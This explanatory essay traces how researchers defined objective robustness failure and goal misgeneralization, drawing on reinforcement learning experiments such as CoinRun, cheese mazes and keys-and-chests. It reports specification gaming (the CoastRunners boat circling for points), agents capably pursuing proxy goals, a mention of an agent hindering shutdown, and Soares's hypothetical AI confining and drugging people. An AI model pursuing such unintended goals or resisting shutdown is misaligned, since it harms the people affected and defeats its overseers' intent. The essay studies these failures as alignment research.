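# Objective robustness failure and goal misgeneralization: three early definitions compared, 2021 to 2022

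## Background: reward, distribution shift and the ideas in place by 2020

Goal misgeneralization is a way in which a trained AI system can fail outside its training conditions. The system keeps its skills, such as avoiding obstacles, planning routes or writing fluent text, but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Researchers distinguish this from a simpler failure, in which the system does nothing sensible in an unfamiliar situation. Three works defined goal misgeneralization in 2021 and 2022, first as "objective robustness failure" and then under its present name, and their definitions cover slightly different cases. All three used terms that researchers in reinforcement learning and AI safety already had by the end of 2020.

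### Policies, rewards and distribution shift

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard set-up, in which an agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step, the agent takes an action, such as a motor movement or a keystroke, and receives an observation, such as a camera image. The agent's policy is the rule that turns everything it has done and observed so far into probabilities for its next action. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and training adjusts the policy to increase either the average reward or a discounted sum of rewards, in which later rewards count for less.

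The reward shapes a system's behavior during training. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out that once training ends, the system's output no longer depends on the objective that shaped it. The output then depends on the rule that training produced, and many different rules can earn the same reward in the same situations.

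The training distribution is the range of situations a system encounters in training and how often it encounters each. The test distribution is the range it encounters afterwards, in an evaluation or in use, and a difference between the two is a distribution shift. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. Alice usually met her friends at restaurants, so "book a restaurant" and "arrange the meeting where Alice prefers" led to the same bookings. When the pandemic comes, Alice prefers video calls, but an assistant that learned the first rule keeps reserving tables. The pandemic is the distribution shift, and booking a restaurant is a proxy, something that goes along with the reward in training but can separate from it later. A great many other conditions stay fixed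 during any training period, and nobody can list them all in advance. The paper mentions cheap clean water and the absence of a major world war.

### Specification gaming

An older and better-known problem lies in the reward itself. In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, most people understand the goal as finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that the company trained on the score, assuming that a high score would mean a well-run race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its passes to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong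 way along the track, but still scored 20 percent higher on average than human players.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define this as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". A student who copies a classmate's homework to get the marks does the same thing. By 2020 they had collected around 60 examples from artificial agents. They trace the boat's circling to badly designed reward shaping, the practice of giving intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn. The points for targets changed which policy was optimal, so the boat scored very well by circling.

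Alice's assistant could book restaurants in a pandemic without any such flaw in its feedback, even if she had rated every booking accurately. The word "proxy" also has different meanings in the two cases. Clark and Amodei use it for the easily measured score that designers substitute for what they want. In Alice's case, the proxy arose in the learned policy, without the designers making any such substitution.

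The contrast is not sharp, because Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" to cover the choice of training environment as well as the reward. In that sense, training an assistant only on pre-pandemic dinners might count as a misspecification. Krakovna, Uesato, Kumar and Kenton, who co-wrote that post, later co-wrote the paper by Shah and colleagues, which is subtitled "Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals".

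### From the reward-result gap to objective robustness

In 2018 Leike and colleagues proposed training a reward model of the user's intentions from the user's feedback, then training an agent on the rewards this model produces. Even if the reward model is good, the agent might not do what the model rewards. They called this the reward-result gap and defined it using inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that the behaviour would maximize. The gap is the difference between the reward model and the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the agent's policy, which is the reward the agent "seems" to be optimizing.

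Leike and colleagues list many causes of different kinds: rewards may be too rare or of the wrong size, training may stall, the agent may explore too little, the situations may change, or an adversary may tamper with the inputs. Most of these make an agent worse at its task. When they discuss how distribution shift affects a policy, they worry that its output will become useless. They consider the problem more severe for the reward model, since further training can sometimes repair a policy while the reward model is intact. They barely discuss agents that remain capable but pursue the wrong goal.

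Hubinger and colleagues focused on that possibility, though only for one kind of system. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through options, such as plans or actions, for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's parameters in training, is an optimizer, and it may produce a network that runs a search of its own. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below" used as the opposite of "meta". Gradient descent selects networks by the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected reward, while the mesa-optimizer selects its outputs by a mesa-objective. Programmers don't write the mesa-objective, and training only favours one that does well in the training environment.

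This gave the field two names for two gaps. Outer alignment means closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intend, and the CoastRunners score fails there. Inner alignment means closing the gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues present a failure of inner alignment as one kind of reward-result gap, and they illustrate it with a maze in which every door during training happens to be red. The two candidate objectives are

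- O_base = 1 if the agent reaches a door, and 0 otherwise;
- O_alt = 1 if the agent reaches something red, and 0 otherwise.

Going to doors and going to red objects are equivalent in training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go just as reliably to either. If it goes to the red objects, "its capabilities might generalize while its objective does not". The later definitions all develop that remark, but they drop the condition that the agent performs an explicit internal search, because such a search is a fact about the network's structure that nobody can establish by watching the agent walk through mazes. Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary, or sufficient, for a system to have a coherent objective.

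*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019), a short note by a co-author of the longer report, develops an idea that had no natural place there. Researchers usually treat robustness as one quantity, how well a system keeps working away from its training distribution. Mikulik proposed two axes, "capabilities" and "alignment", the second of which later writers call objective robustness. A system can fail on the first axis by breaking, or on the second by competently achieving something other than the base objective. He considered the second failure more dangerous in general, because a sufficiently capable agent might, for example, hinder people who try to shut it down. More robustness is therefore not always better, since for some systems total confusion in a new situation is preferable to competent pursuit of the wrong objective. Mikulik acknowledged as a weakness that nobody had an obvious way to tie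 either axis to a measurable quantity.

In November 2020 Hubinger published a set of definitions in response to confusion over all these terms. He starts by calling an agent impact aligned with humans if it takes no actions that we would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic. The other definitions depend on the behavioural objective, which is the objective a system appears to optimize.

Hubinger counts an agent as *objective robust* when the optimal policy for its behavioural objective would do nothing bad by the standard of the base objective used in training. An agent is *capability robust* if it still does well at whatever it appears to pursue when it is deployed outside its training distribution. Because the first definition refers to the optimal policy, objective robustness depends on the agent's apparent goal and not on its mistakes in pursuing it. In the maze, an agent that walks straight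 to red objects is capability robust but not objective robust, because even flawless pursuit of red objects would earn nothing when the objective is to reach doors. Inner alignment becomes one route to objective robustness, available only to mesa-optimizers. An agent with no internal search can also be objective robust or fail to be, so Hubinger's definition covers the failure without assuming that one proposed mechanism causes it.

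Hubinger's definition of *outer alignment*, unlike his others, applies to an objective function rather than an agent. An objective is outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data" is intent aligned, meaning that the optimal policy for the model's behavioural objective is impact aligned with humans. The definition therefore does not depend on the finite training set that the designers used. If that set was too narrow to separate doors from red things, the resulting failure counts as a robustness failure rather than a fault in the reward function. Researchers came to disagree about whether this is the right way to assign the fault, and about which distribution the unlimited data should come from.

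Outer alignment and objective robustness together imply intent alignment, which together with capability robustness implies impact alignment.

### The intentional stance

This scheme depends on inferring an objective from behaviour, which is harder than it sounds. Hubinger and colleagues had already noted that a bottle cap has a behavioural objective if objectives can take the form "1 for doing what it in fact does, 0 for anything else". Any behaviour optimizes an objective defined this way, so knowing that objective is useless.

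In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett deals with much the same difficulty when he asks how a player might predict a chess computer's moves. The player could work from the computer's physical state and the laws of nature (the physical stance), which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. The player could also follow its program and assume that it runs as designed (the design stance), but the best machines had already become too complex for that, even for their designers. The method that works is to ask which move would be most rational, given the rules and goals of chess and the information the machine has (the intentional stance). In 1971 Dennett claims only that one can explain and predict the computer's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, not that it really has them.

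In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes the method as treating the object as a rational agent, working out what beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and then predicting that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. He goes further than he had ten years earlier by claiming that being a believer is nothing more than being reliably predictable by this method. The definitions of goal misgeneralization don't need that stronger claim.

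They do need Dennett's answer to the bottle cap problem, which he gives using a lectern. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but it adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to match. Ascribing beliefs and desires to a chess computer, however, does help people predict what it will do. Dennett adds that anyone is free to adopt this stance or not, but how well it succeeds is an objective matter.

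The intentional stance therefore leaves a gap for failures that occur under distribution shift. Before the pandemic, a goal of seating Alice in restaurants and a goal of following her preferences predict the same bookings, so the stance cannot favour either. In *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, Jack Koch (writing as jbkjr, 2021) accepts that an observer's model of an intentional system will fail under some kinds of shift. Rohin Shah, in a comment, thought that Koch still understated the problem. Shah argued that explaining why a system would behave in some novel way once deployed requires something else, such as details of its mechanism or an analysis of its inductive biases, the leanings of a model and its training method towards some solutions over others. Koch replied that one could also require an intentional model to predict well in new situations, though he granted that this takes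 further assumptions about how the system works inside. Shah seems to have the stronger argument about forecasting, but the definitions use the stance for the easier task of describing what a system does after the shift.

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) adopted Hubinger's term and understood a behavioural objective informally, as a goal under the intentional stance. Hubinger and Shah advised them. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) is the rewritten version, published at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. It gives the failure a new name, credited to Shah, and replaces the informal reading with a formal test. In October 2022 Shah and colleagues, at DeepMind, published a definition that also uses the intentional stance to define a goal but extends beyond reinforcement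 learning. All three definitions needed to specify what counts as a goal, since even a lectern can seem to have one, and what counts as staying capable, for which Mikulik had no measure. They also needed to specify whether the system fails by the standard of the training reward or by that of the people who designed it.

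## 2021: Koch, Langosco and colleagues define objective robustness failure

Hubinger defined objective robustness in November 2020, but nobody had yet trained an agent to demonstrate the failure. Koch, Langosco and colleagues, who met through the research programme AI Safety Camp, trained agents to demonstrate it in four small video games in the first half of 2021. Langosco and a colleague, Sharkey, presented *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* at ICML that year.

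### The definition part by part

The agent learns by maximizing a reward R. Then some aspect of its environment changes, which changes the range of observations it receives. An objective robustness failure occurs if the agent now gets little of reward R because it continues to act capably but appears to optimize a different reward, R′.

The word "because" excludes agents that score low through incompetence. Falling into lava, for example, is a capability failure. Langosco and colleagues illustrate this kind of failure in their 2022 conference slides by changing the contrast of the images that a game-playing agent receives.

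The authors set no threshold for "low reward" or for "capably". In their games, acting capably means doing things such as dodging enemies and finding a route through a maze, which anyone can judge from a video. They also leave open which changes of environment should count. They point out that no system can generalize well to every possible distribution, so anyone who wants a robust system has to assume something about the environments it might encounter. Depending on that assumption, an agent could show objective robustness when its target moves but not when its target changes colour.

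The behavioural objective, R′, is the hardest part to define. Koch, Langosco and colleagues understand it as a goal under Dennett's intentional stance, so an agent has the objective R′ if treating it as pursuing R′ helps explain and predict its behaviour. This excludes random agents, since no goal helps predict what they will do next. It also excludes an "objective" that merely restates the agent's policy, as in the bottle cap problem.

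They stay informal because people already reason intuitively about the intentions of other systems in this way, and because a formal definition of a goal was beyond the scope of the project. As a result, someone has to propose an R′ based on the agent's behaviour, and more than one may fit. In the 2022 version, Langosco and colleagues concede this and say it is enough to show that one plausible proxy exists. That seems right for showing that the failure occurs, because one can establish that an agent isn't pursuing a coin without knowing exactly what it is pursuing. Predicting its behaviour after another shift would require knowing more about its goal.

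### When the failure can occur

Koch, Langosco and colleagues give two prerequisites:

1. The training environment has to be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills.
2. There has to be a proxy R′ that correlates with the intended objective in training but comes apart from it at test, where the two correlate much less or even negatively.

Without the first condition, reinforcement learning tends to produce an agent that has memorized sequences of actions and fails in new levels. The second condition follows from the agent's success in training, because if it scored well on R there, whatever it appears to pursue must have correlated with R.

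The authors consider both conditions weak, because almost every real task needs diverse training and complex environments contain many proxies. But an agent can meet both conditions and still learn to pursue R, so they don't guarantee the failure. The authors think the outcome depends mostly on the inductive biases of the model and the training algorithm. They expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than R, either because a proxy depends on simpler features or because it is denser, meaning that it gives reward more often. They compare this to evolution, which selects for genetic fitness but produced humans who care more about food and love than about the number of their descendants. They also cite earlier work by Singh and colleagues, who found that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when trained on a proxy. A learned proxy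 could therefore help during training and still fail later.

Koch, Langosco and colleagues compare the ambiguity behind objective robustness failure with one in inverse reinforcement learning, where infinitely many reward functions can explain the same behaviour in a fixed environment. Some of these functions differ only trivially, for instance in scale. Others would lead to different behaviour in environments that work differently, and an observer can tell them apart only by watching the agent there. In objective robustness, many reward functions fit the rewards the agent received in training, and these functions can disagree once the environment changes.

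Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, gave the second prerequisite a mathematical form. They sort game levels by whether pursuing the proxy there costs anything:

- A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for R′ in that level is also optimal for R.
- A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for R′ falls more than C short of the best possible return on R.

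Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β the larger share in deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing, and returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Real training rarely finds the best policy, so suppose it finds a policy whose average return is within ε of the best. The theorem is that if α ≤ ε, at least one such policy is optimal for R′ in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best return on R.

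A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. In deployment it can lose more than C on a fraction β of the levels. So the proxy doesn't have to match the reward perfectly in training, as long as the exceptions are rare enough.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues say this shows that the failure is possible, not that it is likely, because they don't model inductive bias. They also prove that the failure disappears under a different training objective, which minimizes the agent's expected regret (its shortfall from the best achievable return) on the levels where that regret is largest. A policy within ε of the optimum on that objective falls at most ε short on R in deployment. The guarantee assumes that developers can train on the rare distinguishing levels and that the reward is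 reliable there.

### CoinRun

All four experiments use Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games with procedurally generated levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few of them. The agents learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Each agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The network received only the pixels of the current frame and had no memory of earlier ones.

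In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10 and is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the episode. For the test, Koch, Langosco and colleagues put the coin at a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level, picking the coin up only when it happened to run into it. They describe R′ as "move right". DeepMind researchers later reproduced the result.

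The authors then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent of the training levels. They counted capability failures, in which the agent died or got stuck, and objective failures, in which it missed the coin and reached the end. Objective failures became rarer as the share of levels with a randomly placed coin rose, and even 2 percent made a large difference. By the theorem above, a policy that ignored the coin could have lost at most 2 percent of the maximum return in the 2 percent run, so a slightly imperfect training process might well have kept that policy, but PPO mostly didn't.

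In the 2022 version, Langosco and colleagues plot a range of up to 20 percent and specify that they counted capability failures in the training levels and goal failures in the test levels, so the two rates don't describe the same episodes. Because an agent that pays no attention to the coin will sometimes hit it anyway, they also added a baseline that measures how often an agent would pick up an invisible coin. Even the agent that had never seen a randomly placed coin in training missed the coin less often than this baseline. The coin seems to have had some influence on the agent, which the phrase "ignores the coin completely" omits.

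In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) reran the experiment to demonstrate a proprietary algorithm from Armstrong's company, Aligned AI. Their standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 test levels. A baseline that only moved right and jumped at random intervals got it in 55.50 percent. They think the difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and they show it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. An author of the 2022 paper confirmed to them that the two teams had used different baselines, so the percentages don't establish how much the coin influenced the original agent.

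Whether a reward counts as "low" depends heavily on the comparison. An agent that gets the coin in most levels doesn't obviously have a low score. Its score looks low next to that of the company's own agent, which got 71.70 percent after a human had picked the right goal from two candidates and the agent had trained further on that goal. The case for an objective failure in CoinRun depends more on what the agent does when the coin is not in its path than on its score.

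### Two mazes

The first maze experiment follows a suggestion by Hubinger. During training, an agent learned to reach cheese that always lay in the upper right corner. In the test mazes, the cheese appeared at random spots, but the agent still went to the upper right corner.

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues varied how closely the cheese's location was tied to the corner. They trained agents with the cheese placed at random within an upper-right region of size 1 to 16, then tested each agent with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Agents trained with larger regions did better, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This surprised them, because the corner was no longer a perfect guide to the reward. In CoinRun, by contrast, placing the coin at random in a small share of levels produced most of the improvement. One difference is that the randomly placed coins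 could be anywhere in the level, while the cheese was always somewhere near the corner.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined 15 of these networks and focused on the one trained with cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. They collected 5,239 mazes in which the cheese lay outside that region and the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. They could predict whether it would with 82.4 percent accuracy from three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the split to the cheese in steps, and from the split to the cheese in a straight line. The network was more likely to go for cheese that was close.

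Mini and colleagues also found that the network represents the cheese's location internally, in eleven channels about halfway through the network. By changing one of the 32,768 values at that point, they could often send the mouse to a place they chose. They conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on the context.

That fits awkwardly with a definition that assigns the agent one objective R′. One could write R′ as "the cheese if it is near, otherwise the corner", which still predicts something. But each further condition brings R′ closer to restating the policy, which the intentional stance was meant to exclude. The 2021 experiment fixed the cheese in the corner, so its agent may have been simpler. However, Mini and colleagues report that the effects of distance were mostly consistent across the other networks.

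The second maze experiment removes location as a clue and makes the agent choose between two visual features. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a forum post of 23 June 2021 by jbkjr (Koch) and Langosco, describes an agent that learned to reach a yellow gem and was then tested with a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went for the star. In the 2022 rerun, the agent trained on a yellow diagonal line and was tested with a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the yellow gem 89 percent of the time in 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

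The training reward doesn't determine whether this is a failure, because it was for reaching a yellow line and the test mazes contain none. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted lines rather than gems. In CoinRun one can count the coins the agent missed, but here someone has to decide how R extends to the new objects before anyone can observe a low score.

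The preference for colour over shape is also less general than it looked. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that shrinking the image to the 64 × 64 pixels the network receives made the line vanish about half the time, and the gem only about 20 percent. Some of the original preference may therefore have arisen because the agent couldn't see the line. They built a simpler maze without this flaw and trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the training levels. Most still went for the yellow gem over the red line, but several had no preference and navigated just as well.

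Ramanauskas and Şimşek then replaced the red line with a green one, and many of the agents went for the line. They suggest this happens because the network receives red, green and blue as three separate grids of numbers, and yellow shows up in both the red and the green grid. An agent can learn to find a yellow line through either grid. One that uses red will later choose a yellow gem over a green line, while one that uses green may choose the line, which can look like a preference for shape. When the researchers trained new agents against a black background and offered them a red and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly. An agent's choice between those two lines accounted for a little over half of the variation in preference between the yellow gem and the red line (an R² of 0.56), less than the researchers had expected.

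"Pursues yellow things" predicts the 2022 agent's choice between those two objects, but it may be the wrong R′ for the next pair. The 2022 conference text describes behaviour in all the experiments as consistent across ten random seeds. With a hundred seeds and more objects, the same training procedure produced agents that were equally capable but pursued different things.

### Keys and chests

In three of the four experiments, the proxy matched the reward perfectly in training, except in runs where the researchers deliberately weakened the match. The fourth, which Matthew Barnett had suggested in 2019, used a proxy that was only a means to the reward. The agent moves through a maze, picking up any keys it comes to. Each chest it reaches uses up one key and earns a reward, but keys earn no reward themselves. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and collecting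 all of them was a good strategy. The test mazes reversed this ratio.

The rules and the reward stayed the same, but the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it tried to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode there. Koch, Langosco and colleagues describe its objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

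This is the least clear-cut of the four cases. An agent that collects surplus keys and then opens every chest loses only time, which lowers its return because later rewards count for less. Langosco and colleagues report a much lower reward in the test mazes than in the training mazes, but the two kinds of maze may not have the same number of chests that can be opened. The agent's behaviour is again the stronger evidence, especially its pursuit of keys in its inventory, which serves no purpose in the game.

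### Low scores and flawed rewards

Koch, Langosco and colleagues distinguish objective robustness failure from reward misspecification by how well the model scores on the reward. A model that games a badly specified reward scores highly on it, as the CoastRunners boat did when it outscored human players by going in circles. In an objective robustness failure, the model scores poorly because it is capably pursuing something else, as the CoinRun agent does when it runs past the coin.

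The test has the practical advantage that researchers can score an agent without asking what its designers intended, as long as the reward can still be computed after the shift. The second maze experiment shows where this stops working.

The test also applies whether or not the reward was a good one. Koch, Langosco and colleagues write that "even with a perfectly specified reward function, objective robustness is still an issue", which implies that the failure can also occur with a flawed reward. Suppose someone trained a boat on the CoastRunners score with the targets always in the same lagoon and then moved the targets elsewhere. If the boat kept skilfully circling the empty lagoon, it would score poorly on its training reward while appearing to optimize a different one. That would be an objective robustness failure by the 2021 definition, although the reward was flawed from the start and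 a boat that found the new targets would not be doing what its designers wanted either.

The definition by itself measures the agent against the reward R, but the 2022 text makes this harder to see by calling R the "intended objective". The name causes little confusion in these games, since the designers did want the agent to get the coin or the cheese. Where a reward differs from what its designers want, "intended objective" could mean either.

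### The authors' doubts

Koch, Langosco and colleagues argue that objective robustness is a natural category, much as robustness to adversarial examples is, because its failures have distinct causes and pose distinct problems. Models that fail after a distribution shift have often relied on spurious correlations. Existing research treats this as one problem, but the authors argue that it can lead to both capability failures and objective failures, which have very different consequences. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trace this distinction to Paul Christiano, who in 2018 separated benign failures of generalization, where an agent stops being capable, from malign ones, where it capably pursues an unintended objective.

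Koch, Langosco and colleagues treat objective robustness failure as a provisional category. They call the notion quite recent and say it may be replaced by a different classification that better captures the problems that occur in practice or has a firmer basis in theory. They are more confident that different kinds of robustness failure exist than that they have distinguished them correctly. They discuss competing uses of the terms in a companion post.

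Koch, Langosco and colleagues make modest claims for their experiments. The games show that objective robustness failures exist and illustrate some of the causes, but they don't prove that the failures will occur in problems anyone cares about. The team bases that claim on a general argument that proxies are common and often easier to learn than the real objective. The team also wanted a more rigorous account of the behavioural objective, partly so that researchers could formalize properties of a model and try to verify them by examining its internal workings.

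## June 2021 onward: can a goal be told apart from a capability?

Koch and Langosco published their companion post, *Discussion: Objective Robustness and Inner Alignment Terminology*, on 23 June 2021, the same day as their forum account of the experiments. The post compares two ways of dividing up the work of getting an AI system to behave well in unfamiliar situations, which differ on what makes a training objective good. A harder problem for both is that when a system fails, an observer may be unable to tell whether its goal or its capability was at fault.

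### Two ways to divide the problem

Hubinger's 2020 definitions are based on what Koch and Langosco call the objective-focused approach, in which designers choose an objective that captures what they want, then try to make the trained model adopt it.

Koch and Langosco credit Rohin Shah with the generalization-focused approach, in which designers first get the behaviour they want on the training distribution, then try to ensure that the model behaves acceptably elsewhere. Ascribing a goal to the model may help designers predict what it will do in a new situation, but they succeed if it behaves acceptably, whatever its goal and even if it has none.

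People who take either approach call the first half of the work "outer alignment", but define it differently. Hubinger has explained that the unlimited data in his definition come from the whole environment, not just the training distribution. In the generalization-focused approach, a model is outer aligned if it does what its designers want on the training distribution.

CoinRun illustrates the difference between these two senses of outer alignment. One reward function could give 10 points for reaching the coin, and another could give 10 points for reaching the far right of the level. The coin was always at the far right in the original training levels, so both functions would have given the same rewards at the same moments. PPO changes the network using only the rewards the agent receives, so two training runs with the same random seed, one on each function, would have produced the same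 agent. If the designers want coins, only the first function is outer aligned in Hubinger's sense, while the training-only sense does not distinguish between the two functions.

The main argument for the training-only meaning is that the model never receives the rewards a function assigns outside training, even though the function may assign one to every possible situation. Correcting those rewards makes no difference unless designers also train the model in those situations. When Koch, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2 percent of the training levels, the two functions would have given different rewards, so the choice between them would have mattered. An objective that is good enough for one training set can therefore be wrong for a broader one.

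Hubinger's meaning also has the advantage of concerning only the objective, so researchers could in principle work on the objective without knowing which network or data others will use. The training-only meaning combines the objective, the data and how well the model learned from them, but designers can check it by watching the model in training. Nobody can run the experiment with unlimited data that Hubinger's meaning depends on.

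The second half of the generalization-focused approach requires only acceptable behaviour, which is a lower standard than pursuing the training objective everywhere. A maze agent that stops moving when it sees an unfamiliar object earns no reward, but its designers may be content with that. They can also retrain the model periodically, so that the world has less time to drift from the training distribution. None of this guarantees good behaviour in every situation. The designers must also decide what counts as acceptable, since the reward does not define it.

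### The circularity argument

An objective robustness failure requires the model to remain capable. But Hubinger's definition of capability robustness leads to an odd result when combined with an account of the behavioural objective from *Risks from Learned Optimization*:

1. A model is capability robust if it performs well on its behavioural objective after the shift.
2. Its behavioural objective is the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning recovers from what it does.
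3. In its simplest form, inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the behaviour is optimal and looks for a reward function that it maximizes.
4. Whatever the model does, then, it performs well on the recovered objective.
5. Every model is therefore capability robust, and no failure is ever a capability failure.

An agent that falls into lava behaves optimally for a reward function that rewards falling into lava, so on this reading it is a competent agent with a strange goal. The same reasoning attributed an objective to the bottle cap, but here it makes plain incompetence count as pursuit of a goal.

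The natural fix is to allow for mistakes, as people do when they assume that someone who loses a game of chess was usually trying to win. An inverse method can do the same if it is given a description of the agent's biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead or seeing badly. But then someone has to decide which parts of the behaviour come from biases and which reflect the goal. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot settle this. The same policy could come from a perfect planner, a planner with the opposite goal that always chooses the worst action for achieving it, or a system with no goal that follows fixed habits. They also argued that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't reliably pick out the sensible one. To call the fall into lava a mistake, an observer has to assume that reaching lava wasn't the agent's goal, which the method was supposed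 to find out.

Koch and Langosco reply that the distinction is a spectrum with clear ends. That seems fair for most of their own cases. An agent that flails when the image contrast changes is near the capability-failure end, and an agent that clears every obstacle on its way to an empty wall is near the goal-failure end. The agent that tried to reach the keys in its own inventory lies somewhere between, because the video doesn't show whether it was pursuing keys or simply couldn't tell the inventory display from the maze.

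A commenter on the Alignment Forum took the objection further, arguing that every robustness failure can be read as an objective failure. If the intended objective is "maximize reward" and the agent doesn't maximize reward, one can always say it was pursuing something else.

Robots that plan by search are the best counterexample. The designers write a reward function, and the robot's program searches for a sequence of movements that scores well on it. Many such programs only try small changes to the current plan, so in difficult terrain they can get stuck on a bad one. The robot then scores poorly on the same function it uses to choose its movements. If we inferred its goal from those movements by assuming that it plans perfectly, we would get a different function, one for which the bad plan was the best.

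This example shows that pure capability failures exist, but it depends on the objective being written in the robot's program, where anyone can read it. A trained network has no such line of code, but researchers can look for other evidence. For instance, they can train the model a little further to see whether the missing skill quickly appears, which is close to the capability test that DeepMind adopted in October 2022. The ICML version of June 2022 addresses the other half of the problem with a formal test for whether behaviour is goal-directed.

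The phrase "performs well" is also unclear. A comment on Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020) objects that the definition doesn't limit which environments count. The comment also describes a well-intentioned AI researcher who is unwittingly building a dangerous system. According to Hubinger, intent alignment and capability robustness together imply impact alignment. This researcher has good intentions but the outcome is a disaster, so the researcher must lack capability robustness. Yet it is hard to say in what sense, since the researcher may be extremely good at building AI.

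The same ambiguity affects how people read the evidence. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) described the examples of goal misgeneralization up to then as "sparse, open to interpretation, and not in themselves harmful". She didn't know whether the evidence was weak because the phenomenon wouldn't affect AI systems much, or because it would appear only once they were more goal-directed. One of the six researchers she interviewed pointed out that calling language models' false statements specification gaming or a simple capability failure was a matter of judgment. She interviewed no sceptics of existential risk, so the doubts she reports come from people who take the danger seriously.

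The distinction is useful in practice, even though some cases are hard to classify. Developers might expect larger and better-trained models to have fewer capability failures, but they have no such reason to expect a model to stop competently pursuing a wrong goal, and greater competence could make the problem worse.

### Soares's objection to the name

By 2023 most writers were calling the failure goal misgeneralization. Soares (2023) objected in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* that the name covers two different problems. He describes two AIs that both seem to be making people happy during training, by telling jokes and buying flowers. The first pursues a concept of happiness that differs from the human one in extreme cases, so once it becomes powerful, it puts everyone in separate cells and pumps them full of opiates. The second never pursued happiness. Its good behaviour came from a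 balance among several other goals, such as getting energy and memory, and that balance shifts when it is deployed and becomes more capable.

Soares thinks "misgeneralization" is misleading in both cases, but more so in the second. He compares the second case to primates that evolved under selection for genetic fitness and then invented condoms. The primates were never aiming at genetic fitness, so they didn't wrongly extend a concept of it to new circumstances. The two problems also call for different solutions. Designers have to make the first AI's concept match theirs even in extreme cases, while they have to get the second AI to care about one concept at all, instead of a mixture that happens to balance in the right place.

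He worries that people who miss this will dismiss both problems as a lack of intelligence. But an AI can understand a concept without pursuing it. A smarter AI would surely know what people mean by happiness, and Soares notes that GPT-4 could already explain why drugging isolated humans shouldn't count.

Steven Byrnes replied that he uses "generalization" neutrally, to mean whatever determines how an agent acts in some situations after being trained in others. The "mis" expresses the programmer's standard, as when someone says software misbehaved. Another reader accepted this but thought "misgeneralization" still suggests there is one natural, correct way to generalize. That reader proposed "malgeneralization" but worried that people might take it to mean malice.

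One can also defend the term by taking "goal" to mean the behavioural goal. During training, one can model the CoinRun agent as pursuing the coin, the right-hand end of the level or the reward itself. Once the coin is moved, the first model no longer predicts what the agent does. An image classifier that has learned to recognize snow instead of huskies fails in a similar way when shown a husky on grass. On this view, the term doesn't imply anything about what the agent represents internally, so Soares's point about primates doesn't count against it. But the term also doesn't distinguish between his two AIs, which he thinks need different remedies.

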